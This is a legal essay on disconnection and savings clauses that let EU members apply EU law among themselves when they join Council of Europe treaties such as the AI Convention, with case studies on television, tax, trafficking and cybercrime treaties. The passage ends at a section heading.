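# Disconnection clauses and carve-outs when regional blocs join AI treaties

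## Treaties, regional blocs and the clauses that separate their rules

On 15 May 2026, the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) during a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU already had its own AI law, the AI Act of 2024, so the ratification revived the old question of whose rules a regional bloc's members follow in dealing with one another when the bloc joins a wider treaty.

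Negotiators have often answered with a disconnection clause, under which the members of a bloc apply the bloc's rules instead of the treaty's in their relations with each other, while every other party can still hold them to the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Consequences of the So-Called "Disconnection Clause" in International Law* (2008) cautions that the phrase is not a technical term and that the effect of each clause depends on its wording. Earlier legal advisers had already found the name misleading in 1989 and suggested "special relations" instead, but the old name stuck. Almost all the examples are in Council of Europe conventions, according to the Council's 2019 legal opinion, *Use of a 'disconnection clause' in the second additional protocol*, and the bloc is the EU. The EU says it wants the clauses because its members have transferred to it powers they once held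 alone. Scholars dispute whether the clauses keep two bodies of law coherent or open loopholes.

### Two organisations, and two ways for the EU to join a treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Justice ministers from its 46 member states met in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 to open the AI Convention for signature, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*. It drafts conventions, and a convention binds only the states that choose to ratify it. The EU is a separate body with 27 members, and it makes law that binds all of them, much of it with direct effect in their courts. All 27 also belong to the Council of Europe. The other 19 include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. (The Council of the European Union, which approved the ratification, is a third thing again: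 the EU institution in which ministers of the 27 governments meet.)

The EU has only the powers, or competences, that its members have given it. In a field of exclusive competence, only the EU may conclude a treaty. Some fields are exclusive because the EU's founding treaties list them. Others become exclusive because the EU has legislated. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU alone may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. This rule builds on a 1971 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The AI Convention fell under it. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the convention and the AI Act coincide to a large extent, that the EU's competence is therefore exclusive, and that only the EU should become a party, which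 makes the convention an EU-only agreement.

Many treaties cover some matters that belong to the EU and others that its members have kept. The EU and its members join these treaties together, and lawyers call them mixed agreements. *Are EU member States still States according to International Law?* (Levrat and Kaspiarovich, 2019) dates the first, with Greece, to 1961. Each member owes performance to the EU under EU law and to the outside parties under international law. *Facultative mixity in the international legal order* (Odermatt, 2020) describes the practice as a novel solution for an organisation with incomplete powers.

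The boundary between the two kinds of agreement is not always clear. *'Facultative' and 'Functional Mixity'* (Govaere, 2019) showed that neither the EU treaties nor the Court had settled whether member states must, may or may not join an agreement alongside the EU when the two share competence. In a case about a trade agreement with Singapore, the Council called this a political choice. In a later case about marine protected areas in the Antarctic, an adviser to the Court remarked on the "astonishing passion" of both sides.

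States outside the EU never signed the EU treaties, so the EU's internal division of powers does not bind them. A member state that breaks a treaty it has ratified cannot excuse the breach by arguing that power over the matter had passed to the EU.

### When two treaties cover the same matter

An imaginary 2030 convention on accidents involving AI is open to every state in Europe. It requires a state that holds records about an AI system that has injured someone to send them, within 10 days, to any other party that asks. In this example, EU law already gives member states 30 days to answer such requests from each other. If France asks Germany for records, does Germany have 10 days or 30?

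If neither text settles the matter, the answer must come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out the general rules for treaties between states. Under Article 3, it also governs relations between states under a treaty that an organisation such as the EU has joined. A similar 1986 convention for organisations had still not entered into force in 2020, but the EU's Court accepts that the customary law behind both conventions binds the EU.

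Article 30 contains the rules for successive treaties on one subject. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, the other one prevails. Failing that, dates and membership decide. When all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty survives only where it is compatible with the later. When the memberships differ, which is the normal case with a bloc, the analysis goes pair by pair:

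- Between two states that have joined both treaties, the later treaty prevails.
- Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty that the two have in common governs.

Germany and Norway share only the 2030 convention, so Germany must answer Norway within 10 days. Germany and France are bound by both the convention and EU law, which allows 30 days. The last general overhaul of the EU treaties took effect in 2009, so the convention is the later treaty, and under Article 30 Germany must answer France within 10 days too. An EU court would apply the 30-day limit instead, because it gives EU law priority over agreements between member states. Germany's deadline for answering France therefore depends on the forum.

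The problem gets worse if EU legislation counts as the later text. In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, considered what happens when a bloc changes its rules after a treaty with a disconnection clause is in place. The group suggested that the changed rules "begin to resemble a new, successive treaty", in a passage that the Council of Europe's legal advisers reproduced. If the same reasoning applied to a treaty with no clause, the 30-day rule would regain priority each time the EU re-enacted it. Few countries outside the EU would be happy with a treaty whose effect depended on when the EU legislated.

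Article 41 of the Vienna Convention limits when some parties to a multilateral treaty may modify it among themselves. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty is silent, the modification must meet two conditions. It must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations, and it must not concern a provision from which no party can depart without defeating the effective execution of the treaty's object and purpose as a whole. The states concerned must also tell the other parties what they intend to change. The 30-day rule would probably meet both conditions, since Norway still gets its records in 10 days. The duty to notify is harder to meet for a bloc that constantly amends its legislation.

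The EU treaties have their own conflict rule, Article 351 TFEU, but it protects only the rights and obligations that members hold under agreements made with outside countries before 1 January 1958 or, for states that joined later, before their accession. Even for these agreements, members must take all appropriate steps to remove any incompatibility with the EU treaties, and in 2000 the Court held that Portugal had to withdraw from an agreement that allowed withdrawal. The rule also does not cover agreements solely between members. The Court refused to apply it to a Czech–Austrian agreement on geographical names because both countries were by then in the EU and no outside country was a party. Láncos (2024), in *Achmea, Kramer and Disconnection Clauses*, sets out the cases.

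The cut-off exists because a state that signed before joining made its promise in good faith and without notice of EU law. A state that signs afterwards knows its obligations as a member and must not take on commitments that would hinder the EU. Every current member had joined by 2013, so none can rely on Article 351 to protect an AI treaty from the 2020s. If the EU wants the relationship between such a treaty and its own law to be clear, it has to be written into the treaty. Láncos reports that Olivier Tell argued in 2001 that the Vienna rules are too strict for members of a bloc and practically force them to ask for disconnection clauses.

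### The devices

Six kinds of clause are relevant here, and people often confuse them. The drafters of the imaginary convention could use any of them.

A disconnection clause might read: "Parties that belong to the European Union shall, when dealing with one another, follow European Union law on any matter that it covers." Only members of the bloc can use it, and only towards each other. Where the EU has no rule, the treaty applies between them as usual. Láncos reports Kamala Dawar's classification of these clauses, in which a complete clause replaces the whole treaty among the members, a partial one replaces certain provisions, and an optional one has no effect until the members make a declaration. International lawyers analyse all of them as conflict clauses of the sort Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. They bind because every party consents to them, including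 those outside the bloc, which gain nothing from them.

Any party can rely on a savings clause such as "This Convention leaves intact any other arrangement, present or future, by which two or more Parties regulate the same matter." France and Germany could use it for their EU rules, and Norway and Iceland could use it for a Nordic agreement. The word "arrangement" matters because an EU regulation is not an agreement between states, so parties could dispute whether a clause that saved only "agreements" covered one. Article 39(2) of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime deals with this by covering parties that have concluded a treaty "or have otherwise established their relations". It entitles states to use their own arrangements but does not require them to, whereas disconnection clauses tend to use "shall". The difference is small in practice for EU members, since EU law already requires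 them to apply EU rules.

A consistency proviso is a condition that drafters attach to one of these two clauses: "… provided that the rules so applied do not defeat the object and purpose of this Convention." Its effect depends on how one reads "object and purpose". On a loose reading, 30 days in place of 10 is a detail. The Council of Europe's legal advisers took the stricter view in 2008 that applying an EU rule below a convention's standards, or using the clause to escape the convention's monitoring, could well breach its object and purpose. If they are right, a clause with a proviso allows members to apply different or stricter rules, but 30 days probably fails the condition. The International Law Commission's study group thought the condition might apply under Article 41 even where the treaty did not state it, at least for changes that the bloc makes after the treaty is concluded.

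A scope exclusion removes a subject from the treaty altogether, as in "This Convention does not apply to AI systems that a Party uses to protect its national security." No party owes the others any duty on that subject, so neither Norway nor France can use the treaty to demand records of such a system from Germany. The AI Convention and the AI Act both have exclusions for national security.

A federal clause is for countries such as the United States and Canada, where states or provinces control part of the treaty's subject. It might read: "A Party with a federal constitution shall carry out this Convention in so far as its central government has power to legislate, and shall commend the remaining provisions to its constituent states." Such a clause reduces one party's duty to all the others, whereas a disconnection clause leaves the members' duties to outsiders intact. Levrat and Kaspiarovich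 use "federal clause" differently, for the practice by which a federation and its units may each conclude treaties. The International Law Commission dropped that idea from its draft code in 1962, just as the first mixed agreements were appearing.

Finally, the EU can join only if the treaty is open to it. A clause admitting blocs could read, "A regional economic integration organisation may become a Party, and shall on joining declare the matters for which it is competent." Many United Nations treaties have such clauses, and the legal advisers observed that these treaties usually contain no disconnection clause. Article 27 of the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments goes further, allowing a bloc to declare that it is competent for everything in the convention and that its members will not be parties. The Council of Europe's AI Convention also has an Article 27, but it covers the relationship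 between that convention and other rules.

### 1,035 pairs

Now suppose that all 46 Council of Europe states join the imaginary convention and the EU itself stays out. There are 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs of states that may one day need records from each other. Both states are EU members in 351 pairs (34%), only one is a member in 513 (about half), and neither is a member in 171. The time allowed for sending the records is as follows.

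| Pair | Number | No clause | Savings clause | Disconnection clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EU members, such as France and Germany | 351 | 10 days under Article 30, 30 days in an EU court | 30 days | 30 days |
| One member and one outsider, such as Germany and Norway | 513 | 10 days | 10 days, unless they share another arrangement | 10 days |
| Two outsiders, such as Norway and Switzerland | 171 | 10 days | 10 days, unless they share another arrangement | 10 days |

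The disconnection clause changes the result only in the first row, leaving the other two thirds of the pairs unaffected. The EU's argument for it is that it removes a real uncertainty among the members without disadvantaging anyone else. A savings clause does the same for the first row, and the two clauses differ in the "unless" in the other rows. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt a good deal of EU law through the European Economic Area Agreement. If they had accepted the 30-day rule in that way, Germany and Norway could use it between themselves under a savings clause. Under a disconnection clause limited to EU members, they would have to apply 10 days even though both preferred 30.

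The 34% depends on which states join. Between them, Agence Europe and the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government treaty database, record that Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have signed the AI Convention. Adding those four to the hypothetical convention raises the total to 1,225 pairs, which lowers the share made up by the 351 pairs to 29%.

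It depends far more on how the EU joins. If the EU joins alongside its members, there are 47 parties and 46 new pairs, 27 of them between the EU and one of its own members. In a 2005 declaration, the EU asserted that disconnection covers those 27 pairs too, saying that members cannot invoke a convention among themselves "or between themselves and the European Community/Union". If the EU joins alone, in place of its members, the convention has 20 parties and 190 pairs, none of them between two EU members, so a disconnection clause would have no pairs to apply to.

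The EU has chosen the second course for the AI Convention, with the first as a fallback. The Council wants the EU to cast 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that follows up on the convention. If the other parties refuse, the Commission, the EU's executive, is to propose that the member states accede as well, which would bring back the 351 pairs of member states.

### Duties that do not come in pairs

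This works because sending records is a reciprocal duty. If the state requesting records and the state sending them agree on a different timetable, no third state is worse off. Extradition is the classic example of such a duty, and mutual assistance in criminal investigations is another. France and Germany can surrender suspects to each other under EU rules and to Norway under a convention, and a German court can easily keep the two procedures separate.

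Suppose the imaginary convention has a second article, which requires each party to make developers assess the risks of an AI system before releasing it. Germany performs this regulatory duty by making and enforcing law for companies in Germany, and owes it to every other party at once. Suppose also that EU law requires the assessment only for the largest systems, and that a small developer in Munich releases a system without one. Under the disconnection clause, Germany applies EU law in its relations with France and the convention in its relations with Norway. But Germany cannot require the assessment for Norway's benefit and waive it for France's, because the developer either has to carry it out or does not.

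The phrase "mutual relations" can be read in two ways. On one reading, Germany must apply the convention in full because it owes that to Norway, and the clause has no effect on this article. On the other, which outsiders fear, EU law governs whatever happens inside the EU, and Norway's right to full application gives it very little.

The law of treaties reflects the difference between the two kinds of duty in its rules on breach. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if Germany commits a material breach by refusing to send Norway any records, Norway, as the party specially affected, may stop sending records to Germany. If Germany stops regulating its developers, there may be no specially affected state, and it would be odd for Norway to retaliate by deregulating its own. Article 60 does not let states respond to a breach by suspending provisions that protect the human person in treaties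 of a humanitarian character. The Council of Europe's lawyers drew a similar distinction in the 2019 legal opinion when discussing the first protocol to the Budapest Convention, which requires states to criminalise certain racist and xenophobic acts. They explained that the protocol did not need to mention the savings clause in Article 39 because an obligation to criminalise is "of absolute nature" and the protocol did not deal with cooperation procedures.

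The legal advisers of 2008 also saw the problem, and their solution does not rely on sorting states into pairs. They noted that states normally carry out standard-setting duties individually, each in its own legal order, and not in relations with one another. For such duties, a disconnection clause should mean only that the EU and its members may choose whether to implement the treaty through national or EU law. The EU law must still conform to the treaty, and if it does not, the members are in breach. This seems the better reading, since any other would empty the promise of full application to outsiders of its meaning. Under this reading, the clause does little more than settle which body of law a government uses. The 351 pairs therefore don't matter in the case of the Munich developer. Norway needs to know whether EU law requires as much of the developer as the convention does, and it can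 find that out only by reading the EU law.

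## Television, tax and the Warsaw conventions: the first disconnection clauses, 1988–2008

Television raises the same difficulty as the developer in Munich. A German satellite channel shows the same advertisements in France and Switzerland at the same time, so Germany can hardly enforce one advertising limit for French viewers and another for Swiss viewers. The Council of Europe nevertheless included a disconnection clause in its European Convention on Transfrontier Television, which it opened for signature on 5 May 1989. Council of Europe lawyers date the practice to the late 1980s, so this clause and one in a 1988 tax convention are among the earliest.

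### Television: two sets of rules that had to match

Clappison (2014) described the bargain behind the convention in *Revision of the European Convention on Transfrontier Television*, written for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. The country from which a channel broadcasts ensures that its programmes meet minimum standards on matters such as advertising, sponsorship, the protection of young people and the right of reply. In return, the other parties guarantee that people can receive the channel and that networks can retransmit it.

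Later in 1989 the European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, adopted a directive on the same subject, called Television without Frontiers. Article 27(1) of the convention dealt with the overlap by requiring Community members to "apply Community rules" among themselves rather than the convention's, except where there was "no Community rule governing the particular subject concerned".

Under this formula, once the Community has a rule on a subject, that rule replaces the convention's between members, whether it is stricter or weaker. The convention still governs a member's dealings with a non-member, as Clappison noted, but the clause has no consistency proviso and gives non-members no express assurance.

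Suppose the directive had allowed 15 minutes of advertising an hour and the convention 12. A German channel that ran 15 minutes would be lawful in France under the directive but would lose the convention's guarantee of retransmission in Switzerland. A channel that wanted both audiences would have to keep to 12 minutes, so it would gain little from the Community's higher limit.

The clause did little harm as long as the two texts matched, and for years European officials kept them roughly in step. Nikoltchev (2006), in *Audiovisual Media Services without Frontiers*, called them "independent but synchronised". The directive did not affect members' duties under existing broadcasting conventions in any field it did not coordinate. The Community revised the directive in 1997, and the Council of Europe adopted a protocol in September 1998 to bring the convention into line. According to the Council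 of Europe's *The revised European Convention on Transfrontier Television and its Explanatory Report*, the protocol took effect only on 1 March 2002, so the convention lagged behind for more than four years.

In 2007 the Community revised the directive again and extended it to on-demand services, with lighter rules for them because viewers choose what to watch and when. The same year, the convention's standing committee, on which every party has a seat, began work on a second protocol. It had a complete draft by 23 October 2009, when Viviane Reding, the European commissioner for media, wrote to Portugal's representative to the EU. She wrote that the convention dealt largely with matters within EU competence and that member states could not make agreements on them on their own. The Commission could bring infringement proceedings against those that did. She was particularly worried about the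 convention's Article 23, because it allowed amendments to enter into force by tacit approval.

Twelve days later the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, postponed the revision indefinitely. Austria complained that the Commission had objected only when the draft was ready, and Jan Kleijssen, a director at the Council of Europe, later told Clappison's committee that Commission officials had taken part in the negotiations. In December 2010 Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the Commission, confirmed that the EU had exclusive competence under Article 3(2) TFEU and did not intend to join the convention, because doing so "would constrain the speed and scope of any future policy response". Kroes promised the standing committee the Commission's opinion on which broadcasting matters remained outside the EU's exclusive powers, but the standing committee had not received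 it by January 2014.

The disconnection clause was in force throughout the dispute but did nothing to resolve it. Germany was still bound towards Switzerland, and because there is only one signal, a promise to Switzerland about advertising also restricts what the EU can later permit on German channels. An organisation with exclusive competence wants control over such promises, which the disconnection clause could not provide because it covers only relations among members. Kroes's remark about speed and scope suggests that this was the Commission's real concern.

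Clappison called it "unacceptable" to block the revision on formal grounds and feared it would set a precedent for other conventions. Jean-Paul Jacqué, a former director general at the Council of the European Union, told the committee that the Commission was right about the law. He said EU members could no longer take part in such a convention, and the EU would have to negotiate a new version with the non-members. Kleijssen accepted that technology was changing quickly but thought the main reasons were political, since the EU did not want to negotiate its advertising rules with anyone else. It also had less need to, because it had extended its directive to several neighbours through bilateral agreements.

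By 2014, 33 states had ratified the convention, and 13 of them were outside the EU. Those 13 were left with a treaty that Kleijssen considered obsolete, partly because it did not cover on-demand services. The convention still bound the 20 EU members to apply rules last updated in 1998 towards the other 13, while the directive required them to apply newer ones. Clappison concluded that the risk of conflict was greater without the revision than with it. That seems right, because the clause had worked only while the two texts were consistent.

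### Tax: from "shall" to "can"

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), drafted jointly with the OECD, commits parties to exchange information about taxpayers, help each other recover unpaid tax and serve documents for one another. These duties are reciprocal, like the exchange of accident records in the imaginary 2030 convention.

Article 27(1) of the tax convention is a generous savings clause, under which the convention and other agreements on tax cooperation do not limit each other. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the amended convention, the aim is to let tax authorities use the most effective instrument in each situation. They cannot combine two instruments in a single case. For example, Danish officials who want help from Sweden can use either the convention or the Nordic agreement on the same subject.

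Community members did not have this choice among themselves. The original Article 27(2) required them to "apply in their mutual relations the common rules in force" in the Community regardless of the rest of the convention, even when the convention offered more help than Community law did.

A protocol of 27 May 2010 replaced that paragraph. In the Council of Europe's *Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters amended by 2010 Protocol* (2010), EU members "can apply" the convention's forms of assistance among themselves "in so far as they allow a wider co-operation" than EU rules do.

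The same protocol prohibits a state from refusing information solely because a bank holds it. Suppose EU law still allowed such a refusal, and Norway and Spain both asked Germany for the records of an account in Frankfurt. Norway would get them under the convention. Under the 1988 wording, Spain would not, because Germany would have to apply the EU rule to a fellow member, leaving Spain worse off than a country outside the EU. The 2010 wording allows Spain to rely on the convention and get the records too.

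The amendment reverses the effect of the clause, so it is hard to call the result a disconnection clause. The old wording kept the convention out of relations among members as soon as a Community rule existed, however little cooperation that rule offered. The new wording lets members use the convention with one another where it allows more cooperation than EU rules, which means someone has to compare the two. The convention can add to EU rules between members but cannot reduce them. This is probably why the paragraph opens with "Notwithstanding paragraph 1", since the general freedom to choose would otherwise let two members pick the convention where it offered less.

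According to the explanatory report, the EU and its members asked for the amendment. The Council of Europe preferred the formula from its recent conventions, and the cover note to its *Draft protocol amending the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2009) recommended replacing the "can apply" text with it. Omtzigt (2010), in *Draft protocol to the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*, agreed on behalf of the Parliamentary Assembly's economic committee and said that the Council of Europe and the European Commission had settled on that formula as early as 2005. The final protocol kept "can apply".

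The standard formula would have been worse for tax collectors because it obliges EU members to apply EU rules among themselves. That would have put Spain back where it was in 1988, unless a refusal to hand over bank records counted as defeating the object and purpose of the convention. Neither the cover note nor Omtzigt explained why the EU preferred its own wording. The most likely reason is that finance ministries wanted every tool available. Omtzigt was writing during a financial crisis, ten months after the G20 leaders had declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over". The episode is evidence against the suspicion that the EU wants these clauses so that its members can do less, since here it asked for wording that lets them cooperate more widely.

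### The Warsaw formula

The formula that the Council of Europe recommended comes from three conventions it opened for signature in Warsaw in May 2005, on the prevention of terrorism, on trafficking in human beings, and on money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The EU's presidency had proposed a disconnection clause for all three, and the same sentence appears in Article 26(3) of the terrorism convention, Article 40(3) of the trafficking convention and Article 52(4) of the laundering convention. The 2007 convention on the sexual exploitation of children also contains it.

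The disconnection clause in the Warsaw conventions begins by providing that parties that are members of the EU "shall, in their mutual relations, apply Community and European Union rules". The television clause covered only Community rules. Until 2009, the Community legislated mainly on the market and related matters, while member state governments agreed measures on police cooperation and criminal law within the Union, often as "framework decisions". A clause limited to Community rules would therefore have missed much of the EU's law on terrorism and trafficking.

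Next, there must be a rule "governing the particular subject concerned". Much depends on how broadly the subject is defined, which the clause leaves open. The trafficking convention lists four circumstances that courts must treat as aggravating in sentencing, including danger to the victim's life and the involvement of a public official acting in the course of duty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on that convention notes that an EU framework decision of 2002 has the same provision on danger to life, but mentions no EU counterpart to the provision on officials. If the subject is "aggravating circumstances", EU law governs it and the provision on officials has no effect between members. If the subject is "trafficking by public officials" and EU law has no rule on that, the convention applies.

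The rule must also be "applicable to the specific case", a condition the television clause did not have. Suppose an EU directive gives trafficking victims from outside the EU time to recover before the authorities may expel them. The directive governs the subject, but it does not apply to a Bulgarian victim in Germany, so the convention does. Under the television wording, a government could have argued that the directive displaced the convention for all victims, including those it did not protect.

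EU rules then apply "without prejudice to the object and purpose of the present Convention". Under this consistency proviso, France and Germany cannot use an EU rule that would undermine the treaty, even if both accept it. The clause ends "without prejudice to its full application with other Parties", so Norway can hold Germany to every article. In 2008 the legal advisers found this wording more precise than that of earlier clauses.

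Filipek's *Disconnection clauses in the Council of Europe conventions* describes such clauses as normally unconditional and automatic, as the television clause was. The Warsaw clause is also automatic, since members do not have to declare that they are using it, but it has conditions.

| Clause | Rules that members apply among themselves | When the convention applies among them | Conditions in the clause |
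|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, 1988 | The Community's common rules | Not stated | None |
| Television, 1989 | Community rules | No Community rule on the subject | None |
| Warsaw, 2005 | Community and EU rules | No rule on the subject, or none that fits the case | Object and purpose; full application with other parties |
| Tax, 2010 | EU rules, or the convention if it is wider | It allows wider cooperation | None, beyond the comparison itself |

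The Warsaw clause is likely to work differently in each of the three conventions. Some duties in the laundering convention are reciprocal, because they concern requests from one state to another to find, freeze or confiscate money. Much of the trafficking convention requires a state to criminalise conduct and protect victims within its own borders, which puts Germany in the same position as with the Munich developer. Germany must still treat an official's involvement as an aggravating circumstance however the subject is defined, because it owes that duty to Norway.

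### The objections and the declaration of 2005

After the Council of Europe's secretariat commented informally on the EU's proposed disconnection clause, the EU's member states agreed to explain why they needed it and how far it reached. They and the Community did so in a joint declaration on 3 May 2005, the day the Committee of Ministers adopted the Warsaw conventions.

The Community and its member states declared that the clause was not meant to reduce the rights of parties outside the EU or increase their obligations. They promised to apply the convention towards those parties "like any party", if necessary through EU legislation. The promise covered the Community only if the Community itself joined. The legal advisers later explained that if only the member states join, outside parties can demand full application from each of them but not from the EU.

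A declaration by one side does not amend a treaty, but under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention it forms part of the context for interpretation if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. The Council of Europe reproduced the declaration in explanatory reports, including the one to the terrorism convention, which makes it hard for the EU's members to take a narrower view of their duties later. The declaration refers to the parts of the convention within the EU's competence, but the clause applies only where an EU rule exists. The EU often has power over a subject but has not yet legislated on it, and in those cases the clause leaves the convention in force among members.

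The strongest criticism on record came from the International Law Commission, where some members argued in 2005 that the spread of such clauses was "a significant negative phenomenon". One view was that the clauses might be illegal because they contradicted the basic principles of treaty law. Others replied that the parties had agreed to them, whatever the political motives, and that it was hard to see what could forbid this. The Commission's study group agreed that the clauses might erode a treaty's coherence, but it was less worried where a bloc's own rules were more favourable than the treaty's or dealt only with technical implementation. The 2010 tax clause fits that exception well, since it lets EU members use the treaty among themselves only where it allows wider cooperation than EU rules do.

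The Warsaw sentence came up again in July 2007, when the Committee of Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who act for the ministers, adopted the convention on the sexual exploitation of children. The Deputies took note of a further EU declaration and asked the Committee of Legal Advisers on Public International Law (CAHDI) to examine the effects of disconnection clauses in international law. The EU sent a contribution and Russia sent comments in response to the first call for observations. CAHDI did not attribute the criticisms in its report to particular governments.

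### What the legal advisers concluded

CAHDI's report, adopted in October 2008, covered only legal effects because the committee considered practical effects a matter of policy that varied from case to case. It concluded that the existing clauses are valid, because international law does not stop negotiators from including them and treaties often give different parties different obligations. It also concluded that the clauses do not cover relations between EU members and other parties, so nobody may interpret them as changing members' obligations to those parties.

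Consent is a good answer to the charge of illegality, but the outsiders may not have known what they were consenting to. CAHDI accepted that some states might not grasp the clause's effect when they adopted it, since EU rules are complex and change quickly. An outsider that cannot identify the EU rule cannot judge whether the rule respects the convention's object and purpose, which makes the proviso hard to enforce. Yet the Warsaw clause includes no duty to tell the other parties which EU rules apply, although in 1989 CAHDI's predecessor had listed such a duty among the questions to study.

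The EU responded by giving CAHDI a list of its legislation relevant to the four conventions and offered to tell the parties about substantive changes to that legislation. CAHDI welcomed this, but the clause itself did not change. CAHDI recommended that in future all parties be able to identify the applicable EU rules and that explanatory reports set out the nature and scope of each clause.

In 2006 the International Law Commission's study group recommended that conflict clauses be as clear as possible, concern specific provisions, leave the treaty's object and purpose intact and, where appropriate, be linked to dispute settlement. The Warsaw clause leaves the convention's object and purpose intact, but it is not specific enough, because it refers to the whole of EU law and can affect any article of the convention. It also has no link to dispute settlement. CAHDI cited the call for clear and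 specific clauses with approval, and it wanted negotiators to ask each time whether they needed a clause at all. It feared that other regions might adopt vague clauses referring to a range of other legal systems.

CAHDI's preferred remedy was for the EU to join conventions itself. The Community already belonged to more than a dozen treaties with a provision admitting blocs. CAHDI concluded that where the Community joined alongside its members, the need for a disconnection clause "may fall away". But the EU evidently wanted both membership and the clause, since it claimed in the 2005 declaration that disconnection also covers relations between members and the EU itself, which arise under a convention only when the EU is a party.

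CAHDI also discussed the name of the clauses again. Jean-Claude Juncker, then prime minister of Luxembourg, had proposed "EU clauses" in 2006. Another suggestion was "transparency clause", although the clauses' main fault was that outsiders could not see what they referred to. On 10 December 2008 the ministers' deputies recommended the Warsaw wording for future conventions, and a year later the Council of Europe tried and failed to add the Warsaw wording to the tax protocol.

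### GRETA and the members of the EU

CAHDI warned that the clause must not weaken a convention's monitoring. This is easiest to test on the trafficking convention, which has a standing body of independent experts, GRETA (the Group of Experts on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings). If the clause excused EU members from following the convention at home, GRETA would have to assess a member such as Germany against EU law or skip the subjects EU law covers.

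GRETA evaluates the parties in rounds. It sends EU members and non-members the same questionnaire, visits each country and publishes a report comparing national law and practice with the convention's articles. In its reports on EU members, it treats EU directives as part of the legal background and asks governments to make changes where they fall short of the convention. This supports CAHDI's reading of standard-setting duties, under which members remain answerable when they rely on EU law.

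GRETA's evaluations are weaker evidence about how the clause operates between members. They mainly cover how a government identifies and protects victims and prosecutes traffickers in its own territory. The clause would matter more when, say, French investigators ask their German colleagues for help, and evaluating one country at a time is a poor way to find out which rules the officials followed. The two sets of rules also overlap so much that the choice between them may make no difference. The trafficking convention and the EU's 2002 framework decision define the offence very similarly, so a German law written for either would probably satisfy both.

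## The cybercrime protocol of 2022 and the asset-recovery treaty of 2026

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in November 2001, before the Warsaw conventions, and has no clause for the EU. Under Article 39(2), any two or more parties may apply between themselves an existing or later agreement on the convention's subject matter. Where their arrangements differ from the convention, they must be "not inconsistent with the Convention's objectives and principles".

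That makes Article 39(2) a savings clause with a consistency proviso. The proviso applies where parties "establish their relations" in some other way. That phrase fits later agreements better than existing ones, so a state with an older treaty could argue that the proviso does not cover that treaty. This argument would be of little help to EU members, since most of their common rules on criminal evidence came after 2001. In their 2019 opinion, the Council of Europe's lawyers wrote that Article 39 had worked well for many years and had let the EU make full use of both the convention and its own law.

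### The mandate of 2019

Investigators often need data that a company holds abroad. Traditionally, they get it through mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities ask another's to obtain the evidence. In June 2017 the parties to the Budapest Convention decided to draft a second protocol with quicker methods. One of these let investigators send an order directly to a provider in another country for subscriber information, which identifies the account holder but doesn't include the messages in the account.

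In April 2018 the European Commission proposed the "e-evidence" package, EU legislation on the same matter. Both drafts covered subscriber information, but the package's orders also covered traffic data and the content of messages, which went further than the protocol was likely to go.

On 5 February 2019 the Commission published draft instructions for its part in the protocol negotiations. They called for "a disconnection clause" under which member states "shall" go on applying EU rules among themselves "rather than the Second Additional Protocol". National experts then revised the draft to accommodate their governments' views, according to the Council of the European Union's *Addendum to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2019). The version that ministers adopted on 6 June, in the Council of the European Union's *Addendum to the Council Decision* (2019), drops the word "disconnection"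 but keeps the rest of the sentence, including "shall", so the demand did not change.

The instructions also help explain why the EU wanted the clause. Ministers were willing to accept stronger safeguards in the protocol than in the e-evidence package, such as notice to the provider's home state, that state's consent, or prior review by a court. But they insisted that these safeguards not affect the e-evidence rules among members. The EU expected to want more checks on orders from outside the bloc than on orders from fellow members, and a single set of rules for both would have slowed orders within the EU.

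### The lawyers' objections

On 12 April 2019 Alexander Seger, secretary of the committee of the parties to the Budapest Convention, asked the Council of Europe's lawyers to compare Article 39 with an EU clause like the one in the trafficking convention. They concluded that the EU clause would be "legally unnecessary and counterproductive from a policy point of view". Article 39(2) already allowed the EU to create its own production orders, even ones broader than the protocol's, as long as it respected the protocol's purposes. A protocol normally relies on the general clauses of its parent convention, and the explanatory report could explain how Article 39(2) applied to EU law.

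The lawyers also doubted that the clauses had much effect. No Council of Europe treaty had used the standard EU clause since 2007, and the secretariat knew of only one case in which it had mattered, a dispute between the Commission and the United Kingdom over television. The lawyers admitted that practice was hard to trace, because the clauses work automatically. Outside Europe, the EU had failed to get such a clause into World Trade Organization agreements.

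Another difficulty, specific to cybercrime, was that the EU cannot sign the Budapest Convention, so the protocol would bind only its members. The lawyers noted that the usual clause does not specify how it works in that situation.

They compared the clause with a state's use of its internal law as an excuse for not performing a treaty, which Article 27 of the Vienna Convention forbids. This argument is weak because a party that relies on a disconnection clause is relying on the treaty itself, to which every other party has agreed. They made a better point about the burden of proof, arguing that the Commission had to explain why a reference to Article 39(2) would not be enough.

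The most likely answer is the proviso, which gives outsiders a reason to judge whether EU legislation is consistent with the convention. The EU could not remove the proviso without changing the text.

### What "may" changes

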